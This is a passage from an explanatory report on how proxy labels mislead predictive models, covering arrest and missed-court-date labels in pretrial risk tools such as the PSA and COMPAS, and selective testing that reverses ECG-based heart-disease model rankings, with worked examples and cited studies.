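Counting hidden crime can also make a tool that seems unfair look fair. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested it on 55,031 people. Judged by arrests, the score overestimated the risk of white offenders. (One passage in the paper says it underestimated their risk, but adding hidden white offenders could only correct an overestimate.) An α of 0.03 could make the score calibrated. In the test by score level, this took 1,001 hidden reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

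The researchers could place the hidden recidivists wherever they would change the result most, so these extreme cases don't show that COMPAS is miscalibrated for crime. But arrest data alone can't establish that it is calibrated, because the gaps in detection needed to overturn the finding are much smaller than the one between Memphis and Nashville.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the crimes that had not led to arrest and applied the result to the PSA. They started with 10,000 people who had arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They took arrest rates by age, sex and race from national surveys, using people's own reports of drug offenses and drunk driving and victims' reports of most other crimes. They estimated the number of crimes by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate, which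 is the correction formula with f set to zero. They then randomly assigned the crimes that had not led to arrest, giving more to people with more past arrests.

When the researchers compared Black and white people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records, the average new-arrest score was higher for Black people by 1.1% of the scale's range. When they matched people on arrests plus simulated crimes, the gap was 7.1%, or about a third of a point on the six-point scale. For the violent-arrest score, the gap rose from 0.9% to 4.7%. These estimates apply national arrest rates to one county, and the simulated crimes can't show what any particular person did. But the gaps stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed how they distributed the crimes. A similar comparison of Hispanic and white people gave unstable results.

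The error enters the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score through its inputs. The PSA gives points for past convictions and pending charges, and people whom police catch more often will have more of both. Even with perfect records of what happened after release, a court could therefore give different scores to people who had committed the same crimes.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

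Adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model every input they have, reasoning that useful information will improve its predictions and useless information will do no harm. This reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy, as arrest is for crime.

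Suppose the two groups from earlier are neighborhoods of 100 people each, and the same 50 people in each offend every year. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first neighborhood each year and 60% in the second, regardless of whom they arrested before. After one year, 20 people in the first neighborhood and 30 in the second have an arrest on their record.

In the first neighborhood, 80 people still have clean records. Of these, 30 are offenders (38%), and police will arrest 12 next year (15%). In the second, 70 people still have clean records, of whom 20 are offenders (29%), and police will also arrest 12 (17%). A clean record is better evidence of innocence in the second neighborhood because police catch more of the offenders there. People with clean records there are therefore less likely to offend than those in the first, but more likely to be arrested.

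A model that knows only whether someone has been arrested before gives everyone with a clean record the same score. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, but police make more arrests in the second. A model that also knows the neighborhood will give people with clean records higher scores in the second, which is correct for predicting arrest but wrong for predicting crime.

| Model's inputs | AUC for next year's arrests | AUC for next year's crimes |
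|---|---|---|
| Past arrest | .680 | .750 |
| Past arrest and neighborhood | .696 | .725 |

A developer who can see only the first column of results will add the neighborhood.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. If, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, the extra input is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse, leaving it out gives a smaller average squared error on the target. This form of the result applies when the model's prediction changes by a fixed amount for each unit of the extra input. The danger depends on systematic error in the label, because if the label differed from the target only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, adding an input would never make the best possible predictions worse.

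A developer can calculate the correlation with the label but usually has to guess the correlation with the target. One study illustrates this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. It compared a model that used age and number of past arrests with a larger one that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model was better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and the larger one was better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data could not be used to tell which assumption was right.

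The PSA doesn't use a person's address, so it avoids the most obvious input of this kind. Its points for past convictions are harder to assess, because convictions reflect both what people did and how closely police were watching.

### A case in which researchers could see the target

Health care provides a rare example in which researchers had both the label and a much closer measure of the target. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra help to those with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The target was the patient's need for care, and the label was spending.

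At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm could have predicted costs perfectly and still sent help to the wrong people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

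Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their argument about extra inputs on a synthetic version of the same data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health, without past spending or demographics. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size they tested, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these patients. It also selected more Black patients.

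A count of chronic diseases is much closer to need than spending is, and it was already in the data, though it may miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. Courts have no equivalent measure of crime. People's own reports of offending and victims' accounts would come closest, but the national surveys that collect them can't be matched to the defendants a particular court released.

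### Can a court still learn from arrests?

Arrests can reveal large differences in risk even if detection rates vary. Suppose that police arrest no innocent people, and that their detection rates for two groups differ by a factor of at most 1.5 (for example, 40% and 60%). If one group's arrest rate is more than 1.5 times the other's, its crime rate must be higher too. In Lovins and Magnuson's data from Multnomah County, people with the PSA's violence flag had new violent arrests at 1.74 times the rate of people without it. For the two groups to be equally violent, police would have to be 1.74 times as likely to catch a violent offender who had the flag as one who didn't. That could happen if police watch people with violent records more closely, but it would be a large difference within one county.

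Outcomes that police don't record offer another check. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the released defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court were also more than twice as likely as released defendants overall to be arrested again. If arrests reflected only where police patrol, we would not expect a model trained on court attendance to predict them so well. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the term *outcome cross-validation* for training a model on one proxy and checking whether it also predicts others. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a missed hearing can lead to a warrant and so to renewed contact with the police, and because the model's inputs included past records, which policing affects.

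The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that courts should not predict "any arrest" in place of serious crime just because arrests are easier to count. If the risk that matters is serious crime, and no available data fairly represent how often it happens, then a court has no basis for predicting it. Developers cannot simply adjust the scores either, because the right adjustment depends on true offending rates, which are generally unknown. The correction formula has the same problem. But Mayson does not recommend going back to judges' intuition, which draws on the same unequal past less visibly.

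*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) objects to treating rearrest as the truth when testing methods for making algorithms fairer. Errors in arrest data are correlated with race, and their size can't be estimated because there are no true outcomes to compare the data with. The paper also quotes Mayson's recollection of working as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests revealed little about a Black man. The same record suggested that a white man was really bad news, but a score that counts arrests treats the two records as equal.

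Bao and colleagues also raise a legal objection. US courts accept only a few concerns as grounds for detention before trial, among them flight and violent crime. A new arrest for shoplifting may be excellent evidence of shoplifting but have little bearing on whether a judge should have jailed the person, and better detection of crime would not change that.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the statistical argument for using arrests works best for large differences between people who live under the same police force, while the strongest objections concern comparisons between people whom police treat differently. A judge has reason to take the violence flag seriously as a rough warning, but much less reason to trust a one-point difference in the new-arrest score between defendants from two neighborhoods, or a claim that the score is equally accurate for Black and white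 defendants.

### Other ways a label can mislead

Measurement error is one of five problems that Guerdan and colleagues group as *target variable bias*. The other four arise when the decision a model informs can also affect the outcome, as a bail decision can.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example from bail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The label differs from the target | Police never learn of an assault |
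| Intervention effects | Earlier decisions changed the outcome | A court sends reminders to people it considers risky, and they turn up |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible after only one of the possible decisions | A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a hearing |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions left some kinds of people scarce in the data | Judges detained most defendants with violent records |
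| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | A relative's promise persuaded the judge and got the defendant to court |

Several of these problems can affect the same label, and fixing one may leave the others in place. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening, called the Oracle Test. Evaluators imagine a model that predicts the label without error and consider what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of arrest would still give scores of 0.20 and 0.30 to the two groups that offend equally often. A more accurate model won't remove the remaining concerns, because they are about the label.

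Researchers who study how people use such predictions have mostly ignored these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on model-assisted decisions. In 66, the researchers assumed that the label was the same as the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. Under those assumptions, anyone who departs from an accurate model's advice will usually seem mistaken. A judge who discounts the new-arrest score of a defendant from a heavily policed neighborhood would do worse in such an experiment, even if the judge estimated the risk of crime better than the model did.

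## What a missed court date records

Of the three outcomes in the PSA's report, failure to appear seems by far the easiest to observe, because the court is present when it happens and writes the record. The record doesn't depend on anyone reporting to the police or on the police finding anyone. Clerical errors also seem rare, judging by Severson and colleagues' check of New Mexico's records.

This is a good argument for trusting the failure-to-appear label more than the arrest labels, but it assumes that courts agree on what counts as a failure to appear, and that an absence is what the judge wants to know about.

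### How courts count

Kirby (1979), in *Failure-to-Appear*, cites a survey in which 51 pretrial programs used 37 different measures of failure to appear. Some of the variety comes from how programs calculate the rate. In one of Kirby's examples, a program has 200 defendants with a total of 500 hearings, and 20 of the defendants miss 30 hearings in all. The failure-to-appear rate is 10% if the program counts people (20 out of 200) and 6% if it counts hearings (30 out of 500).

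Most studies count the people who miss at least one hearing, so their rates rise with the number of hearings. If a defendant has a 5% chance of missing any one hearing, the chance of missing at least one is about 10% with two hearings and 34% with eight. In North Carolina, the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab (2022) found that nonappearance rates for non-traffic misdemeanors were twice as high in cases that took six months as in cases that took three. A slow court will record more failures to appear from the same defendants.

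Counting events has the opposite problem, because a few people can account for much of the total. The Appeal's *The 'Failure to Appear' Fallacy* describes a newspaper investigation which found that 29 people in Harris County, Texas, many of them homeless or mentally ill, accounted for 235 bond forfeitures.

Courts also differ on which absences count. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, National Institute of Corrections, 2022) explains that most systems count bench warrants, which are judges' orders to arrest someone who didn't come. Some judges issue the warrant immediately, while others wait until the end of the day or give the person time to come in. Since 2020, Michigan has given many first-time absentees 48 hours to come in. Under a court settlement, Harris County counts a missed misdemeanor hearing only if the judge issues a warrant and either the police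 arrest the person on it or it is still open 30 days later.

Suppose a woman's car breaks down on the way to a Monday hearing, and she gets to the courthouse on Tuesday. A strict judge will already have recorded a failure to appear. In Michigan or Harris County, she would probably have none on her record. The label therefore depends on the judge's response as well as the defendant's absence. Texas Appleseed (2026), an advocacy group, makes the same point about using Texas warrant counts to measure missed dates, since warrants are a court's response to an absence.

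Courts can influence how many people miss their dates. After a federal judge ordered Harris County to release people who couldn't afford bail, one of the county's judges accused 14 colleagues of scheduling hearings less than 24 hours after release to raise the failure-to-appear rate. Whatever the judges' motives, a missed court date can depend on the court that records it, even though it doesn't depend on the police.

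Most of these differences matter little within one court whose rules and record-keeping stay the same. They matter more for a tool like the PSA, whose developer pooled cases from many jurisdictions, and for anyone comparing failure rates between places. Kirby describes a national study in which failure rates rose between 1962 and 1971, possibly just because clerks had started keeping better records.

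### Flight and other absences

The law professor Lauryn Gouldin argues that "failure to appear" combines behaviors that have little in common, and divides them into three categories.

| Category | What happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| True flight | The person leaves the jurisdiction | Travel restrictions, electronic monitoring or, in extreme cases, detention |
| Local absconding | The person stays in the area but keeps avoiding the court | Stricter conditions of release |
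| Low-cost nonappearance | The person misses a date but is easy to bring back | A reminder, a ride or a different time |

Low-cost nonappearance covers forgetting, illness, missing notices and lack of transportation. It also includes some deliberate absences by people who aren't fleeing, such as skipping a hearing to keep a job. A homeless man in Lake County, Illinois, told interviewers that he had missed court because his shelter required him to stay at a library until 2:30 p.m., and he risked losing his bed for the night if he left.

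Courts rarely record the category of an absence, so nobody knows how common each category is. The closest national figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009* (2013), which covers the 75 largest US counties. The table shows percentages of all released defendants. Because of rounding, the last two columns don't always add up to the first.

| Most serious charge | Missed a court date | Returned | Still missing after a year |
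|---|---|---|---|
| All felonies | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| Murder | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Robbery | 10% | 10% | Almost none |
| Drug trafficking | 18% | 15% | 3% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 28% | 22% | 5% |

The other 83% made every appearance. The 3% is a share of everyone released, so about one in six of the defendants who missed a date were still missing a year later. Kennedy and colleagues mistakenly give it as a share of those who missed a date, which would make long absences very rare even in that group.

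People charged with vehicle theft missed court more than five times as often as people charged with murder, but the two groups were equally likely to be missing a year later. People charged with robbery missed court twice as often as those charged with murder, but almost all who missed came back. Courts release few people charged with murder, so the murder percentages are based on few cases. They still show how a ranking by missed dates can differ from a ranking by flight.

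Being missing for a year is only a proxy for flight. The bureau calls these people fugitives whether they have left the state or are living at home. Some may be hiding, while others may face charges so minor that the police never looked for them. A measure of long absences therefore depends on police effort, the same problem that made arrest a poor label for crime.

### Why people miss court

In a survey by the Crime and Justice Institute, 432 people in Jefferson County, Kentucky, and Salt Lake County, Utah, explained why they had missed court. *Failure to Appear in Court* (Currin, 2026), a research review for a Wisconsin county, reports that 79% gave two or more reasons. The most common were forgetting the date and not knowing about it. Among people who gave only one reason, 32% hadn't known about the hearing, 28% had no transportation and 19% forgot, according to *Pretrial Research Highlights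 in 2025*, a digest from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Few said they had avoided court on purpose, though people with more serious charges were more likely to say so.

A national poll had similar results. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Court Reminders Have Broad Bipartisan Support* (2025) reports people's main reasons why they or someone in their household had missed a hearing: 37% said forgetting, 18% said work or other obligations, and 8% each said a missing notice, no ride, and fear of jail. These answers cover traffic, family and civil cases as well as criminal ones, so they may be weak evidence about people facing felony charges.

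Neither survey is a good way to count people who flee. The Crime and Justice Institute surveyed people booked into jail on a warrant for missing court, so it could not reach anyone who had disappeared. This is the selective-labels problem again, because researchers can learn the reason for an absence only if the person comes back or the police catch them. People jailed for missing court also have a motive to say they forgot.

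Older studies that used court files to classify absences found that more of them were deliberate. Kirby cites two that put the share at 51% and 64%. But researchers at the time inferred intent in many ways, and some treated an absence as deliberate if the warrant was still open the next day. By that standard, a person who didn't know about the hearing would count as having avoided it.

The effect of reminders is better evidence because it doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own motives. Currin cites a finding that reminders reduce missed dates by 20% to 40%. Some of the people who respond may have planned to skip the hearing until a message warned them about a warrant, but even they were probably not trying to flee. The remaining absences are harder to interpret, since a reminder doesn't help someone who lacks a ride or child care.

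Some people miss a hearing while they are in the courthouse. In 1977, New York City's Criminal Justice Agency interviewed 193 people who had returned to court after missing a date. According to Kirby, who warns that the answers may not be reliable, 21% said they had come to the building but missed their appearance, and 6% said they hadn't heard their names called.

### The police and lawyers who don't come

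Witnesses and attorneys also have to appear in court. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2024) examined ten years of cases from Philadelphia. Defendants missed at least one hearing in 19% of cases, while an essential witness or private attorney did so in 53%. The second figure is higher partly because it combines several people per case, but police officers, victims, other witnesses and private attorneys each had substantially higher rates than defendants.

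People miss hearings for many reasons, so these figures don't show that Philadelphia's police officers are a flight risk. Courts treat absence as a sign of evasion mainly when the absent person is the defendant. Other people's absences may also raise the rate at which defendants miss hearings. If a case can't go ahead without a witness, the court may have to set another date, which the defendant could then miss.

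The study began when the researchers, who were using court clerks' notes to measure defendants' failures to appear, noticed how often police and victims were missing, co-author Megan Stevenson told APPR. The court could see these absences all along, but researchers hadn't studied them before. Whether an event becomes a label depends on someone deciding to count it, as well as on whether anyone saw it.

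### Attempts to redefine the label

Some organizations have tried to fix the problem by changing the name. For its work in Lake County, Safety and Justice Challenge (2023) replaced "failure to appear" with "recorded court absence." Like the PSA's change from "new criminal activity" to "new criminal arrest," the new name describes what the record contains.

Kennedy and colleagues propose recording missed court dates according to what the defendant does next. A missed date would count as a "court nonappearance" if the defendant contacts the court, a lawyer or a supervising agency within a set time, or comes in voluntarily, and as "abscondence" if the defendant makes no attempt to resolve it.

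A Michigan task force proposed dividing missed court dates by whether the person intended to avoid or delay the case. Intent is closer to what a judge means by flight, but a clerk can't observe it. A clerk can easily record whether the person called the court, though a call is an imperfect sign of intent. The rule that Kennedy and colleagues propose would count a person who never received the notice, and so never called, as having absconded. Their rule would work best in courts that contact people after a missed date and give them an easy way to return.

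### Observable for which question?

A record of a missed court date reliably shows that a defendant was absent from a hearing, but even an error-free record is a poor label for whether the defendant fled. Observability therefore depends on both the label and the question it is used to answer, so it makes little sense to call failure to appear "well observed" without saying what one wants to learn from it.

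| Label | Question | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Was the person absent from a hearing? | High, within a court that counts consistently |
| Missed court date | Did the person flee? | Low |
| New arrest | Did police arrest the person? | High |
| New arrest | Did the person commit a crime? | Low, and uneven between groups |

Arrest follows the same pattern, but its errors mostly run the other way. Arrest records miss many offenders but include few innocent people compared with records of missed court dates. If we treat the 3% of released felony defendants who were still missing after a year as the ones who fled, the detection rate for missed dates is 100%, because all of them missed one. But 14 of the other 97 in every hundred also missed a date, so the false-record rate is about 14%. The missed-date label therefore includes nearly five times as many people who didn't flee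 as people who did.

This difference affects what a judge can infer from a low score. A defendant who flees will miss a hearing unless the case ends first, so the chance of flight can't be higher than the chance of a missed date. If a defendant has an 89% chance of making every appearance, as in the PSA's sample report, the risk of flight is at most 11% and probably far lower. An 85% chance of avoiding arrest doesn't limit the risk of crime to 15%, because the person may offend without being caught.

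A high failure-to-appear score is much less informative about flight. Since most missed dates are not flight, a model trained on them will mainly predict the other kinds of absence. In a San Francisco study that Currin reviews, people with unstable housing were nearly 1.5 times as likely to miss a hearing as those with stable or transitional housing. But leaving the jurisdiction usually takes money. A model could therefore correctly rate a homeless defendant as more likely to miss a hearing than a wealthy one with a second home abroad, even if the wealthy defendant is more likely to flee.

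The PSA's inputs have the same weakness. A past missed court date adds points to the failure-to-appear score, whatever the reason. The Appeal describes a New York man whose record showed an open warrant when a judge set his bail at $3,000. He had missed the earlier court date because he was in the hospital with a heart condition.

Judges in New York were supposed to consider the risk of flight, but the study by Kleinberg and colleagues reports reductions in missed court dates, and its data don't show how much flight the model would prevent.

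Absence is the right target for a score that helps a court decide whom to remind about a hearing or how many cases to schedule for a morning, because the reason someone is missing matters less for those decisions. When a court decides whether to jail someone before trial, it needs to know whether the person will evade justice, which the same score predicts much less well.

The arrest label can also include missed hearings. Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* reports that nearly every US jurisdiction allows new charges against a person who misses court. Its *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?* estimates that at least one in eight jail bookings is connected to a missed date. Depending on how a county codes these bookings, somebody who forgets a hearing could have both a failure to appear and a new arrest on record, without having fled or done anything most people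 would call a crime.

Failure to appear still has one advantage over arrest because a court can improve the label. The court already knows about every missed hearing, so it can record whether the person called, when they came back and what reason they gave. Kennedy and colleagues also propose a narrower measure of new crime that would count only arrests that lead prosecutors to file charges. This would exclude some arrests based on little evidence, but it would still miss offenses that never led to an arrest.

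## Targets that the model's inputs cannot reveal

A court could fix every problem with its labels and still fail to predict many missed hearings. When a defendant's car breaks down on the way to court, the clerk can record the absence correctly, but none of the nine facts that the PSA uses indicates that the car was about to fail. *Recoverability* is how much a model's inputs reveal about its target, and it differs from observability, which concerns the labels.

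An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. To check for blocked heart arteries, doctors use cardiac catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart and inject a dye that is visible on X-rays. The X-rays can clearly show a blockage in a patient whose ECG looked normal. For such a patient, a model that reads only the ECG has a very accurate label but little information from which to predict it.

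If every patient had a label, uninformative inputs would do limited harm, because the model would have an AUC near .5 and nobody would rely on it. But when labels exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, a model can look accurate among those patients and do worse than guessing for everyone else.

### How selective testing distorts accuracy

Doctors usually reserve a definitive test for patients who already look ill, which distorts estimates of how well a cheaper test works (the verification bias mentioned earlier). *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013), a US government evidence review, illustrates this with 300 men who have raised levels of a prostate protein in their blood. Cancer is present in 16 of the 100 men with the highest levels and in 20 of the other 200. A rule that flags the top 100 therefore catches 16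 of 36 cancers, a *sensitivity* of 44%.

Only a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and men with higher levels are more likely to get a biopsy. If half of the top group and a fifth of the others agree to one, doctors find 8 cancers in the top group and 4 among the rest. A rule that flags the top group then seems to catch 8 of 12 cancers, or 67%. Its false-alarm rate also seems higher than it is, because the top group makes up 54% of the biopsied men without cancer but only 32% of all men without cancer.

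One error makes the rule look more accurate and the other makes it look less accurate, so their combined effect on overall accuracy is hard to predict. In one study that Bradley and colleagues review, the blood test's estimated AUC for men under 60 was .69 before correcting for the missing biopsies and .86 afterward. In another, where 64% of the men had a biopsy, the correction made almost no difference.

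The most direct remedy is to give everyone the definitive test. *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998) followed 814 patients with chest pain who agreed to have an ECG during exercise and an X-ray of their arteries. The exercise test detected only 45% of those with disease, a lower share than in earlier studies, but it correctly cleared a higher share of those without disease.

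### Untested patients who count as healthy

Many developers of medical models count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens if doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. More of that group's sick patients then count as healthy in the data. A model trained on the data underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who follow the model test the group even less.

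In records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, Black patients were less likely than white patients to get blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. The records don't show whether the two groups were equally ill, so the difference suggests undertesting but doesn't prove it.

Undertesting doesn't always distort a model's ranking of patients by risk. If doctors set a higher threshold for testing one group but still test its highest-risk members first, the patients with positive labels will still tend to be those at highest risk. When Chang and colleagues simulated undertesting in a lower-risk group, the AUCs for the two groups differed by at most .01. The gap grew much larger when the undertested group was at higher risk. It also grew when the signs that prompted a test were poor predictors of the disease in that group, as might happen if doctors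 looked for men's heart attack symptoms in women.

These results assume that the model's inputs include every direct cause of the disease. Chang and Wiens (2024) make a similar assumption in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Their method corrects the labels by replacing each untested patient's label with the model's own estimate, retraining the model and repeating. This can work if tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk, which is often not the case when the only input is an ECG.

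### How a normal ECG comes to look dangerous

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer drop that assumption in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They divide a disease into a part that shows on the ECG and a part that doesn't. A patient with a normal ECG will usually have catheterization only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. Those signs often point to the hidden part of the disease.

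Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs and 1,000 have alarming ones. Hidden disease affects 100 patients in each group. Visible disease affects 20 patients in the first group and 300 in the second, and nobody has both kinds. Among patients with normal-looking ECGs, doctors test 80% of those with hidden disease, because of their other signs, and 5% of everyone else. They test 90% of patients with alarming ECGs, regardless of other signs.

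| | Normal-looking ECG | Alarming ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 120 of 1,000 ill (12%) | 400 of 1,000 ill (40%) |
| Tested patients | 81 of 125 ill (65%) | 360 of 900 ill (40%) |
| Untested patients | 39 of 875 ill (4%) | 40 of 100 ill (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true of the tested patients, but the model would rank the untested patients' risks in reverse order if a hospital used it on them.

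Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the reversal comes from. Let π be the share of all patients who have hidden disease. For a given ECG, let a be the chance that doctors test a patient with hidden disease, and b the chance that they test a patient without it. The odds of hidden disease are then

among tested patients: π / (1 − π) × a / b

among untested patients: π / (1 − π) × (1 − a) / (1 − b).

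In the example, for tested patients with a normal ECG, multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by .80/.05, or 16, gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% chance of hidden disease. For untested patients with a normal ECG, the chance is about 2%. For an alarming ECG, a and b are equal, so the chance is 10% whether or not the patient was tested.

The ranking reverses if tested patients with normal ECGs have enough extra hidden disease to outweigh their lower rate of visible disease. Here, their rate of hidden disease is 54 percentage points higher than that of tested patients with alarming ECGs, and their rate of visible disease is about 29 points lower. In the earlier bail example, the relatives who came to court made the risk estimate for a single record too low. With ECGs, the size of the error depends on the input, so the error can also change how patients are ranked.

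### When the ranking falls below chance

In a simulation used to test this, the ECG is a single number from 0 to 1. The chance of visible disease rises with this number from 5% to 35%, while hidden disease is unrelated to it. Doctors also see a clinical sign that is missing from the model's input. The sign appears in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of patients without it.

A setting called λ (lambda), which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how doctors choose whom to test. At λ = 0, they test half the patients at random. At λ = 1, they test 90% of patients with the sign, and test the rest at a rate that rises with how alarming their ECG is. Hidden disease accounts for 70% of all cases.

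When testing is only slightly targeted, the model's AUC among untested patients rises a little, because doctors test some of the hidden cases and so remove them from that group. The AUC then falls sharply once λ passes about .4, drops below .5 near λ = .6, and reaches .38 when testing is fully targeted. When testing stays fully targeted and the share of hidden disease varies instead, the AUC falls below .5 once hidden disease makes up roughly 35% to 40% of cases. A score for visible disease alone stays above .5 in both experiments.

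The scores were calculated directly from the simulation's known probabilities, so each is the best possible estimate of risk among tested patients, and more data wouldn't help. The ranking reversed only when selective testing and hidden disease were both present.

### Why reweighting fails

Reweighting, the usual correction for selective labels, doesn't solve this problem. It gives each tested patient a weight of (1 − e) / e, where e is the patient's estimated chance of being tested. In the example with 2,000 patients, doctors test 12.5% of those with normal ECGs, so each tested patient with a normal ECG gets a weight of 7. The 125 tested patients count as 875, which matches the number of untested patients. But the 81 who are ill also count seven times, so the share who are ill stays at 65%. Weights based only on the ECG can change how much each kind of ECG matters in training, but not the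 share of ill patients within a kind.

In a version of the simulation with sampled patients, this correction left the AUC at .378. Weights based on the true chance of testing, which took into account the sign that the model couldn't see, raised it to .638. Among patients with normal ECGs, someone tested despite lacking the sign gets a large weight because they represent many untested people like them, while someone with the sign represents few and gets a small weight.

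A hospital could do the same only if it had a record of why doctors ordered each test. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) likewise finds that weighting recovers a model's true accuracy when the testing probabilities are right, and warns that unrecorded patient characteristics can make them wrong. Even with good records, if doctors almost never test a certain kind of patient, the few they do test may have to represent thousands, which makes the results unstable, as Chang and Wiens point out.

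Training on visible disease alone, without any weights, also gave an AUC of .638 in the simulation. However, this approach requires labels that separate visible from hidden disease, and its probabilities were less accurate for disease as a whole because they left out the hidden cases.

### The hospital results

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in emergency-department records from an urban academic hospital. They further trained three general-purpose ECG models on visits that led to catheterization within ten days. The models learned to predict *revascularization*, in which doctors reopen a blocked artery with a stent or bypass it with surgery. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs of .740 to .770.

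The researchers also applied the models to 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody had examined these patients' arteries, so the outcome was a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days, a combined measure of serious heart problems and death. The AUCs were .381 to .478, meaning that patients whom the models rated as higher risk were, on the whole, less likely to have an event.

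A second experiment varied the target while keeping the training method the same. It used about 18,000 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the data had an X-ray of the arteries. All had been assessed for *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that takes several forms:

- An *infarction*, or heart attack, is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood. In a STEMI, the ECG trace has a characteristic shift in one segment.
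- An NSTEMI is an infarction without that shift. Doctors identify it mainly through troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.
- An occlusion infarction involves a fully or almost fully blocked artery, whether or not the ECG has the STEMI pattern.
- In *unstable angina*, the heart is short of blood but has no muscle damage that a troponin test can detect. The ECG may be normal.

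The table gives each model's AUC for its own label in Chongqing and for two outcomes at the first hospital.

| Model trained to predict | Own label, Chongqing | Revascularization, catheterized patients | Cardiac event, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion infarction | .866 | .636 | .709 |
| STEMI | .908 | .638 | .693 |
| NSTEMI | .737 | .626 | .680 |
| Unstable angina | .618 | .486 | .310 |
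| Any acute coronary syndrome | .648 | .687 | .517 |

Among untested patients, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest occlusion scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. When patients were ranked by the unstable-angina model's scores instead, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, since patients with very low or very high scores had more events than those in the middle.

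If a hospital chose among these models by how accurately they predict revascularization, it would pick the one that predicts any acute coronary syndrome, which is nearly useless for untested patients. The three models from the first experiment score even higher on that measure, but they rank untested patients backwards.

### How far the hospital results can be trusted

The outcome for untested patients is an imperfect substitute for the disease. Many people with a missed coronary syndrome have no serious event within 30 days, and some people have an event for other reasons. The records may also miss more events in patients who look healthy. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for a review of a chest-pain score, notes that patients with abnormal ECGs are more likely to have repeated troponin tests, which makes a diagnosis more likely. This difference in testing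 would make normal ECGs seem safer than they are and exaggerate the reversal.

Deaths don't depend on how often anyone measured troponin, and the three revascularization models also tended to give lower scores to patients who died than to those who survived, with AUCs of .387 to .442. But frailty could explain this result. Doctors may decide against an invasive procedure for very frail patients, who are more likely to die of something else, so a model that has learned which patients get stents could give them low scores.

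The unstable-angina result may also have a simpler explanation. The label counts suggest that patients with heart attacks were used as negative examples for that model, so it could have learned to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina. Those signs predict later cardiac events, which would help explain why the model's AUC for such events was below .5 (.402) even among catheterized patients. This would not explain why the revascularization models failed, but it makes the .310 weaker evidence for the effect of selective testing.

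The simulation proves that selective testing can reverse a ranking. The hospital data also show reversed rankings, but they don't establish that doctors' unrecorded reasons for testing are the cause. Whatever the cause, the reversal matters to someone deciding how much to trust a model. The models for occlusion infarction and unstable angina take the same kind of input and were trained by the same method, yet one is useful for untested patients and the other is misleading.

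### Choosing how much to trust each output

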